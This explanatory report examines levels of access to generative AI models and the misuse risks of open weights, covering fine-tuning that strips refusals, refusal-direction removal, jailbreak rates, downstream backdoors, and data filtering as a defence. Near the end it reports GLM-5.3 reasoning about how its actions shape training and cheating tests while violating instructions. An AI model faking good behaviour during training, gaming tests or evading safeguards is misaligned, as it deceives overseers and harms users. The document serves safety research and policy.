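# Openness and misuse risk in releasing generative AI models to outside developers and communities

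## Levels of access to a generative model

A generative AI model is a program that produces new text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney run on such models. The company or research group that trains a model decides who else may use it, and how. It can keep the model for its own staff, sell access over the internet, or publish the whole model for anyone to copy. Opening a model lets outsiders find its faults, improve it and build defences with it. It also gives access to people who want to use it for fraud, hacking or fake sexual images, and leaves the developer with less power to stop them.

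A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that store what it has learned. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares them to dials that an algorithm keeps adjusting during training until the model predicts its training material well. Engineers also call these numbers parameters and count them to give a model's size. Anyone with a copy of the weights and big enough hardware can run the model without asking its maker.

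They can also fine-tune it, which means training the finished model on new examples to change how it behaves, for example so that it answers in better Thai or writes in a law firm's house style. Fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the data and computing used in the original training. One form that needs little computing leaves the model's weights unchanged and produces an adapter, a small add-on file that hobbyists usually call a LoRA. A derivative is a model made from another one by fine-tuning, merging or compressing it.

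Some safeguards against harmful use are in the model's weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others run on the provider's computers, such as filters that scan requests and answers, limits on how much one account can send, and monitoring to identify abusive customers. The difference matters when someone has a copy of the weights, because the copy includes only the trained refusals.

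Several kinds of outsider want access to generative models. Application builders put a model inside a product, such as a tutoring app. Fine-tuners adapt one to a language or a trade. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the state-run People's Daily, describes two examples: AI Singapore built a model for Southeast Asian languages on top of Alibaba's Qwen, and the Chinese screen maker BOE built one for its display factories from Chinese open models. Researchers probe models for faults, and those who study a model's inner workings usually need the weights. Hobbyists run models on home computers and swap adapters. Anyone who builds on, changes or deploys somebody else's model is a downstream developer. Most downstream developers rely on model hubs such as Hugging Face, ModelScope and Civitai, which store models for download, or on cloud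 companies that run published models for customers without the hardware.

### From internal use to full openness

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) set out the scale that most later writers use. Its six positions are fully closed, staged release, hosted access through an app, access through a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. Later that year, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) drew a similar scale with a separate step for downloads limited to approved people. The table below leaves out staged release because it is a way of moving along the scale. The table also lists hosted fine-tuning separately, where outsiders change a model that they never receive.

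| Level | What an outsider can do | What the developer can still see, change or withdraw | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Read whatever the developer chooses to publish | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher, at its announcement |
| Vetted testers | Try the model on agreed terms | Everything; the developer knows each tester and can end the arrangement | Anthropic's first Mythos model |
| App or API | Send requests, receive answers, build products on the API | Sees the traffic; can change the model or its filters, slow or block an account, shut the service down | Claude, GPT |
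| Hosted fine-tuning | Also upload training examples and use the changed model on the provider's computers | Sees the examples as well as the traffic; can refuse a training job or delete its result | GPT-4 |
| Weights for approved users | Download, run, study and fine-tune in private | Knows who received a copy and can turn away new applicants; cannot see use or make sure of deletion | Meta's first Llama |
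| Public weights | The same for everyone, plus passing copies on | Can take down its own copy or publish a better version; has no hold on the rest | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Weights with data and code | Also inspect the training material and repeat the training | As for public weights | OLMo, Pythia |

Developers limit access to their models for different reasons. In 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release over cybersecurity concerns and offered it through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Many developers use several levels of access at once. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some model families but keep their most capable systems behind an app or API.

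Most commercial access happens through an API, and its controls create problems for honest customers. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider can authenticate users, limit their traffic and cut them off at any time. But the provider can also change, without notice, the model a customer's product relies on, and monitoring means someone else may handle the customer's confidential material. A hospital or a law firm may want the weights for these reasons, rather than to escape a safeguard.

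Hosted fine-tuning gives outsiders more power than its place in the middle of the table suggests. New training examples can override a model's refusals even when the weights never leave the provider, and this can happen without the customer intending it. The provider still has a chance to notice, because it holds the training examples, runs the fine-tuned model, and can test that model before handing over access.

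Limiting downloads to approved users is the least stable level of access on the scale. Solaiman points out that researchers share things with colleagues, and that the developer cannot check whether an approved user lends out a login, shares a screen or forwards the files. In 2022, Stability AI released a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked twelve days into the hosted stage. Solaiman still considers approval a useful barrier because it slows the model's spread, though it cannot guarantee containment.

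### Why public weights are the boundary

Zhang places the critical line at the point where weights become public. While the weights are private, a developer that discovers a new kind of abuse can tighten a filter, retrain the model, ban the account or switch off the service. These measures do not affect a copy on someone else's machine. The holder can run it offline, alter it, rename it and pass it on, usually without the developer's knowledge. Deleting the original from a model hub reduces the number of newcomers who find it, which Solaiman and colleagues count as a modest form of control, but any existing holder can upload it again elsewhere.

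A downloaded model lacks the safeguards that surround a hosted one, because they are not part of the file. Trained refusals do come with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals out. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". They add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training through small changes that look harmless, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

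A developer that publishes a dangerous model cannot correct the mistake. If it instead holds back a model that turns out to be harmless, researchers and builders lose some months of use, but the developer can still publish it later. This is a good argument for waiting while evidence about a model is still coming in. Its strength depends on whether the developer would learn anything by waiting and whether a rival is about to publish an equally capable model anyway.

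Keeping a model closed does not fully protect it. Thieves can steal weights from a company's servers, and outsiders can infer facts about a hosted model by querying it, as the research group EleutherAI did when it estimated the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API. But the developer can still defend against both risks by monitoring for suspicious queries and continuing to improve its security after release.

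### Open-weight, open-source and usable

Companies often call a downloadable model "open source", though they usually release less than the term implies. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight releases, which let anyone download and run the trained weights, from open-source releases, which also include the training data and code so that others can reproduce the model or study how it was made. Pythia, OLMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM are open-source by this definition. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between because NVIDIA has published much of their data but not all of it.

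Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires of open-source AI. Users can change such a model freely without being able to find out what it was trained on. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that organisations should be cautious because "we might not know what's in there."

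The weights matter most for misuse because they let someone repurpose a model, and Özcan and colleagues focus on weights in governance for this reason. Publishing the data and code as well mainly helps people who want to check the developer's work. Someone could also adapt training code to build a harmful system from scratch, as Solaiman warns, but they would still have to pay for the training.

Someone who is allowed to download a model may still be unable to run it. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish availability, whether the developer has released something, from accessibility, whether a particular person can use it. Accessibility depends on computing resources, technical skill, convenient software, and how well the model works for that person's task and language.

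A model's parameter count gives a rough estimate of the hardware needed to run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes; compressed to four bits, they take up 1.4 terabytes. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives the same two figures and concludes that running the model on a consumer graphics card is practically impossible. By the rule of thumb in *Beyond Release*, running a model takes about 20% more memory than storing it, so the compressed version needs nearly 1.7 terabytes. NVIDIA's H200, a data-centre chip, holds 141 gigabytes and cost about $32,000 in early 2025. Running the compressed version would therefore take twelve H200s, which would cost about $384,000, not including servers.

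Older models were less demanding but still expensive to run. Even when compressed, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, needs at least eight H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 in total. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure and computing, at 27%. Smaller models are easier to run. A cut-down version of DeepSeek's R1 with 8 billion parameters runs on a personal computer. By September 2026, the best model that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the overall leader on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of capability tests.

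Most people reach the largest open-weight models through a company that hosts them. The host can filter requests and close accounts to limit misuse, much as the provider of a closed model does, though the host now decides whether to do so instead of the developer. A customer with enough money and skill can avoid these controls by renting servers and loading the weights themselves. But a closed model with an easy-to-use chat interface may reach far more would-be criminals than an open model that needs a server room. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) gives the example of a man who used ChatGPT before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025.

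### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The modern argument about release began in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI feared people would use to produce fake news and spam. OpenAI published it in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters in February to the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, it studied possible harms, both internally and with outside partners. The approach divided researchers at the time, and some still recommend it. Over the next three years, the largest companies mostly kept their strongest language models closed, while models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open.

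In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its first Llama models only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a file that users pass directly between their own computers. After that, the approval process did little to limit who could get the weights. Solaiman's warning about restricted downloads had also appeared in February. Meta made the next version, Llama 2, available for general download in July. In its 2024 report *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, judged the evidence too thin to extrapolate from and recommended that the government monitor open weights.

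Chinese developers then took over much of the field. In Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, all four entries for 2023 are American or French. Eight of the nine entries from April 2025 to August 2026 are Chinese, including the last, Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, drew wide attention to the Chinese approach.

Companies publish model weights partly for commercial reasons. When the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity, and it stopped taking new subscriptions within three days. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that publishing the weights lets such a company spread its model on other firms' hardware. This is more useful to a laboratory when US export controls limit its supply of advanced chips, though Chan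 does not think the controls explain the whole strategy.

Staged releases can now be short, and the hosted stage for Moonshot's next model lasted about eleven days. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced access by app and API in late October 2026 and promised the weights by November 4. The company met that date, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face. Solaiman estimated that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. Fixing the date in advance leaves little room for findings to change the plan.

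At the start of December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) places about three months behind the best closed models. The strongest American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1. *开源AI的竞争不是“零和博弈”* (胡, 2026), a commentary from a Chinese state newspaper, counts more than ten open models with over ten billion parameters released in October alone. Its list of releases around the turn of the month includes Mistral's Le Chonk from France, Tencent's Hunyuan 4, and Inkling 2 Small from the American start-up Thinking Machines.

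Open models are widely used, though downloads far exceed users because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. China's industry ministry puts worldwide downloads of Chinese open models above 10 billion, according to People's Daily. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites Hugging Face data in which Chinese models account for 41% of downloads over the year to July. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, found that 79% of the developers it surveyed used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

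The developers also build on one another's work. According to 胡, Thinking Machines trained Inkling 2 Small partly on records of Kimi K3's reasoning, and Mistral took some of Le Chonk's design from DeepSeek.

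## How opened models are misused

Fraudsters, hackers and terrorists can build on a published model, just as Thinking Machines and Mistral did to make new models. A developer that publishes weights cannot choose who builds on them. Misuse gets easier at each step from internal use to public weights, and the reason changes along the way.

### Why wider access adds risk

Opening a model through an app or an API can expand its users from a few hundred employees to millions of people, a few of whom want help with a crime. Most of those few have no special skills. If the model refuses a harmful request, they reword it or copy a jailbreak, a prompt that someone else has found to get past refusals. The provider can see these attempts and respond to them.

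Outsiders can fine-tune a model on their own material to add abilities and to weaken its refusals. When the weights are public, they can do this on their own machines.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once a model's weights are released, the developer can no longer monitor how people use it, notice patterns of abuse, or trace an incident back to whoever caused it. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu that publishes open-weight models itself. The loss of monitoring also affects later releases. A hosted provider that catches a fraud ring learns how the ring worked and can adjust its filters. The developer of a downloadable model rarely gets that information, so it prepares its next model knowing less about how people abused the last one.

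Removing a model's safeguards takes some effort, but only one person has to do it, because everyone else can download the result. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face holds thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss. These numbers measure supply and are a poor guide to harm, because a novelist whose current model refuses to write a murder scene may want the same file as a would-be poisoner.

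### Four kinds of actor

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might exploit an open-weight model into four tiers, according to their means.

| Actor | Means | What they can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Standard software, published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools | Run a model as they find it, without changing the weights |
| Skilled developers | One server and publicly available tools | Make adapters, fine-tune and edit a model on a modest scale |
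| Professional teams | Engineers who can work on the whole system | Fine-tune the full model and build agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks in many steps |
| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, money and computing comparable to a developer's | Get close to the most that the weights can do |

The tiers matter most when actors in one build on the work of another. A professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and upload the result to a hub under a new name. A skilled developer might then compress it to fit a cheaper machine, or add an adapter for another language. An ordinary user who could have done none of this can then download and run the finished file. Judging a release by what a typical downloader could do alone is therefore a mistake. Tse and colleagues recommend asking what a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights, since that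 actor's work may become available to everyone.

They also argue that the risk from the largest models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing. This is compatible with the account of work flowing down the tiers, because how far an altered copy spreads depends on the model's size. An altered copy of a small model runs on a home computer and can reach all four tiers at once. An altered copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about twelve data-centre chips even when compressed, so ordinary users can reach it only if somebody hosts it. Legitimate hosts can refuse, but a criminal host can sell access, though it must then pay for servers and its customers may expose it. The protection that size provides weakens as small models become more capable.

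### Accidental damage and inherited flaws

Some of the harm involves no bad intent. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes malicious tampering, where someone sets out to make a model harmful, from accidental tampering, where a developer weakens a model's safeguards while adapting it for an innocent purpose. A shop might fine-tune a model on old customer-service conversations and find that it answers delivery questions much better. The same training may also cause the model to answer requests it used to refuse. The shop will probably miss this because it tests the model only on delivery questions.

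Accidental damage to a model's safeguards is easier to remedy than deliberate damage. A business that fine-tunes a model can repeat the safety tests afterward, or run a guard model, a second model that checks requests and answers for signs of harm. Developers sometimes publish a guard model with the weights. A determined attacker running the weights can switch it off, but an honest business has no reason to. Tse and colleagues value guard models for that reason, and because they deter some unsophisticated abusers.

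A bias or security weakness in a base model turns up in every product built on it. When thousands of products are built on a few base models, one flaw can make many of them fail at the same time. The original developer can publish a corrected version, but each downstream developer has to choose to install it, and some will have stopped maintaining their product.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that open-weight models often go through several rounds of modification in different countries. Any contributor between the original developer and the final user can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular signal. Here the victim is the person who downloads the model in good faith, and they may have no way to find out which contributor was responsible.

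### How well refusals survive

Outsiders can remove a model's trained refusals cheaply, and no published open-weight model has a dependable defence against this. In the broadest comparison so far, Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight language models of up to 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering, some innocent and some malicious. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging one. They scored the results from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were.

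Each of the 21 models had at least one setting that pushed its score above 0.74. Five were versions of a Llama model to which other researchers had added defences against tampering, and those failed too. Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Without that condition, some models appeared very dangerous after tampering when they had become too incompetent to be much use to a criminal.

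A high score means that a model will try to help, but not necessarily that it can. For example, a small model stripped of its refusals may give a confident but wrong answer about making a weapon. But Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between intact and stripped models widens as models get larger. Refusals therefore matter more on the most capable models.

### Training models to resist tampering

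One response is to train the model so that later changes do less damage. Some methods simulate an attack during training, then use the altered model's behavior to adjust the original so that the attack works less well. Another, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity whenever it starts to process a forbidden topic. Related "unlearning" methods are meant to erase knowledge of such topics from a finished model.

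Casper and colleagues compared researchers' early reports on their own defences against hostile fine-tuning with tests by outside teams. The researchers often reported that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. In the outside tests, the best defences held for only several hundred steps, and many failed within dozens.

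The gap arose partly because inventors tended to test their defences against a narrow set of attacks, often the same sort they had trained the model to resist. A defence that holds against one attack can fail against another, and the outcome also depends on details that look minor, such as how much the weights change at each step. A real attacker would keep trying until something worked, and an inventor who runs one fixed test learns little about whether a defence would withstand that. Hossain and colleagues add that defence papers used different attacks and measures of success, so readers could not compare them. Much of the knowledge that defences were meant to erase was also only hidden, and it returned after a little further training.

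The defences that held up better usually made the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. This is a serious drawback for a developer competing for users, who can choose a rival's undamaged model instead.

Even if tamper resistance really raised the number of training steps an attacker needs from a hundred to a few thousand, it would add less protection than it appears to. Someone equipped to run a hundred steps already has the computer, software and know-how to run more, and the extra steps cost very little. Tamper resistance begins to matter when the attacker faces a different kind of obstacle, such as needing scarce data or expertise.

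### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to make an open model harder to misuse by removing hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), first posted in August 2025, tested this on biology relevant to dangerous pathogens. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). The models shared one design and differed in how the researchers had filtered the text.

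The filter had two stages. A simple program first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a specialist word list, about 8% of the main training text. A small language model could then read the flagged documents and decide which to remove, using less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they dropped every flagged document from the main training text and used the second stage only in one version of the final 50 billion tokens.

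They then gave the models a public test of harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the questions came without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of general ability outside biology. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, one such safeguard.

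In the University of Oxford's announcement, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." Later work makes that claim hard to defend. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the same 10,000 steps as the amount of training needed to undo the filter, which they estimate at roughly ten hours on one H200 chip, or about $50. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also took part in *Deep Ignorance*.

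The $50 figure applies only if the attacker already has suitable training material, which may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the harmless collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Assembling a dangerous one would take rare expertise and would itself be risky. A filter may therefore work well against a hobbyist but poorly against a professional team that includes a biologist. If such a team published its retrained model, the hobbyist would no longer need that expertise.

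O'Brien and colleagues also found other limits to filtering. Their models could not recall the missing biology, but they answered questions well when given the relevant passage. This matters because models now routinely search the web while they work. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using such passages, but none of the defences withstood further fine-tuning combined with the supplied text. The experiments also relied on multiple-choice questions and fairly small models that had not been through the usual training to follow instructions, so they provide little evidence of how much a large modern assistant could help with a real project.

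Filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. Dangerous biology depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Writing a threatening message or propaganda requires no rare facts, and removing toxic text from training data has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic. In computer security, most of the knowledge that helps attackers break into a system also helps defenders repair it. Casper and colleagues also note that the version of filtering OpenAI used for gpt-oss proved ineffective. Developers usually publish too little about their filters for outsiders to work out why some succeed and others fail.

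### What the 2026 experiments add

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether filtering training data still works as models grow. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which lets a developer keep the harmless parts of a text. Filtering became more effective with size. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing to match an unfiltered model on the unwanted subject. It was also ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

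Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins and help biologists predict, for example, what a mutation will do. These models are small and usually come with public weights. Developers of biological models have already relied on filtering training data. For example, Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Maiwald and colleagues trained versions of ESM-2 with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

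The filter limited larger models more than smaller ones. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models gained only about 36% as much skill as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, compared with 99% as much for other proteins. The 36% figure has a wide margin of error, from 13% to 60%, and most of the measured loss came from one family, the retroviruses. The filter made almost no difference in some other virus families, so an average over all viruses makes the protection look more even than it was.

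Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost skill. For the largest model, this took between 12 and 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost at most $79. By the usual rule of thumb for estimating training compute, that is less than half a percent of the computing used to train the original model. The computing needed for recovery rose faster than model size. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, was 20 times the size of the 150-million version but needed at least 30 times as much computing. If that trend continued up to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, undoing a filter would become expensive, but the experiment did not include models that large, and computing keeps getting cheaper.

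A third approach confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so the developer can remove it before publishing the weights. The developer could then offer the complete model to trusted biologists and the reduced one to everyone else. So far, researchers have shown this approach only at small scale. For now, filtering is the most durable protection for open weights, and it protects mainly against people who lack the data or skill to reverse it.

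### Misuse on record

The clearest criminal use of open-weight models is to make child sexual abuse imagery. Modified image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic versions of this material, according to Casper and colleagues. Misuse in other fields is less well documented, and accounts of it often mix real misuse with laboratory tests.

In cybercrime, Casper and colleagues cite 2025 research that identified versions of open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Their existence shows that someone thought them worth making, but not how many criminals use them or whether those criminals do better than others who rely on ordinary software or a hosted chatbot. Providers of hosted models also find abusers among their own customers and ban their accounts.

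Extremists ranging from jihadists to neo-Nazis already use AI to make propaganda (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning rather than transform terrorism overnight. Propaganda does not require the best model, so a group that loses access to one system can turn to another. Open weights mainly make this propaganda harder to trace. A hosted provider can add a watermark, a hidden signal that marks text or pictures as machine-made, but someone running a model on their own computer can leave it out.

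The best evidence on terrorist operations comes from Juelich, who interviewed former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram in 2025 and early 2026. They said they had begun using AI years earlier, and Juelich reports that the group has used it in combat and in its daily work. FAR.AI's *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026), a summary of an event held by that safety research group, claims more broadly that terrorists increasingly use language models to develop weapons and plan attacks. It supports this with a link to a newspaper article about Boko Haram, so it may not be evidence of a second case.

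Cases involving individuals are harder to interpret. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, describes a teenager whom Montreal police arrested on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly using AI. Neither this case nor the Cybertruck bomber's use of ChatGPT establishes that the person would have been less dangerous without a model.

Hosted models also do badly in safety tests. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its staff prompted them. A month earlier, CBS News reported in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* that three in five models had failed a safety test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. These results weaken any argument that treats hosted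 models as safe by default, but a count of real misuse should exclude them because they come from tests.

### Why hosted models dominate the incident record

The provider of a hosted model can search its own traffic for abuse. Outsiders usually discover misuse of a downloaded model only if the police seize a computer, a victim's investigators recognise the tool, or the user talks about it. In a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people misuse a hosted model and 1,000 misuse a downloaded one. If the provider catches one in ten of the first group and outsiders discover one in a hundred of the second, the record will contain 100 cases involving the hosted model and 10 involving the downloaded one, even though equal numbers of people misused each.

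Part of the difference may be real, since easy-to-use chatbots reach more casual criminals, but the raw counts cannot separate this effect from the difference in detection. Counting altered models on public hubs skews the comparison the other way, because anyone can find those files, while a jailbreak of a hosted model may stay in a private chat.

Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse on comparable hosted systems as a guide to how people misuse downloaded ones. This is sensible for common crimes such as fraud, where most offenders take the easiest route. It will work less well for careful offenders, who have the best reason to avoid a service that records their requests.

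No known catastrophe has depended on AI, and one would be much harder to miss than a fraud. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) treats a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as credible but still in the future, and illustrates it with invented scenarios. Capable open-weight models have been downloaded millions of times, and if having one were enough to carry out a mass killing, someone would probably have done it. Would-be attackers most likely still lack other things, such as materials, laboratory skill or the patience to see a plan through.

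The record so far is less useful for predicting future misuse. Meta's first Llama leaked in early 2023, so the record covers less than four years. If AI-enabled catastrophes happened once every fifteen months on average, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in that time. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because the models keep improving. Most of the record comes from models much weaker than the ones people can download today, and at the start of December 2026 the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro had been public for only a month.

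## What outside scrutiny gives back

Outside researchers, as well as attackers, download new models to see what they can do. In six weeks of autumn 2026, four outside groups published assessments of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The first was from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's researchers followed. Their paper, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so readers have reason to be wary of the comparison, but anyone with the weights and enough hardware can repeat the GLM-5.3 tests.

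The other two groups found problems in how the model behaves. Højmark and Newman (2026) read transcripts of routine tests for the safety organisation Apollo Research. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, they report that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its present actions might shape later models through training, although nothing in the test mentioned training. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until its training was over. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the AI security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks and, in separate tests, violate its instructions.

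### What each level of access allows

Many faults show up in ordinary use. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators only had to send requests and read the answers to find that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Other researchers with the same access found that safety training often fails in languages with little text online.

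Researchers can learn only so much about a model by prompting it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that when a hosted system refuses a request, an outsider often cannot tell whether a filter blocked it, the model itself produced the refusal, or the app cut the answer short. The provider may also change or retire the model halfway through a study.

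Fine-tuning helps testers find out how much a model could help someone determined to misuse it. A model that refuses to explain an attack may still have the knowledge needed to carry it out, so the tester first trains it to comply and then measures its ability. Hosted fine-tuning is enough for this if the provider's terms allow it. The same access lets defenders build security tools. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites a team that fine-tuned a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities and went on to win the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

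Some research requires access to a model's weights. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In open models, they found that refusal depends largely on a single direction, or pattern, in those numbers, and that removing it stops the model from refusing. Other researchers found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Thinking Machines credits public weights for these discoveries. The discoveries help explain why refusals are so fragile, but they also gave people who make "uncensored" models a way to remove refusals with little computing.

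A full audit needs the training data and code as well as the weights. Højmark and Newman want researchers to study, throughout training, the kind of reasoning they found, because a model that fakes good behaviour does so while training can still change it. Such study requires records and intermediate versions of the model, which a developer does not release by publishing the finished weights.

### Safety classifiers from gpt-oss

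In October 2025, OpenAI released two safety classifiers, guard models that can also check website posts, by fine-tuning its open-weight gpt-oss models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), an ordinary classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples rather than from the rule behind the labels, so changing the rule means retraining it. The new models take a written rule along with the content, reason about how the rule applies, and return a verdict with their reasoning. A gaming forum could write a rule against discussing cheats and revise it later that day without retraining the model.

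OpenAI tested the classifiers by giving them several rules at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. On ToxicChat, a public test made from real chatbot queries, both new models did slightly worse than GPT-5. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat them, and that they are too slow and costly to check everything on a large platform.

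This is weaker evidence for openness than it might seem, because OpenAI built the classifiers itself, using a method it had already developed for its own products, and could have done so without publishing gpt-oss. Outsiders contributed mainly by testing. ROOST, a non-profit that builds shared safety tools, spent months helping to work out what developers needed, trying the models and writing the documentation. Discord and two smaller companies also took part in early tests.

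Public weights made more difference to who could use the result. The smaller classifier fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, TechInformed reports, so a small forum can check its members' private messages without sending them to OpenAI. In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-made rules for protecting teenagers, which developers can adapt and use with the classifiers.

### Why finding a flaw may not fix it

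Open-source programmers have long held that if enough people read the code, they will find every bug. When someone reports a bug in ordinary software, the maintainers usually fix it and publish a new version, which reaches most users through automatic updates. Governments help to organise this work. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes Gold Eagle, a US scheme meant to check reports of vulnerabilities that AI has found and to coordinate the distribution of patches at scale.

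A hosted model is even easier to repair than software. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, users did not have to install anything. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two cases.

Holders of a flawed copy have to replace it themselves. Malicious holders will keep the version that suits them, and honest ones may have good reasons to wait. Retraining a model to remove one fault can change how it behaves elsewhere, so a business that has fine-tuned the old version must fine-tune the new one and test its product again. But the business can also attempt its own repair without waiting for the developer, which a customer of a hosted model cannot do.

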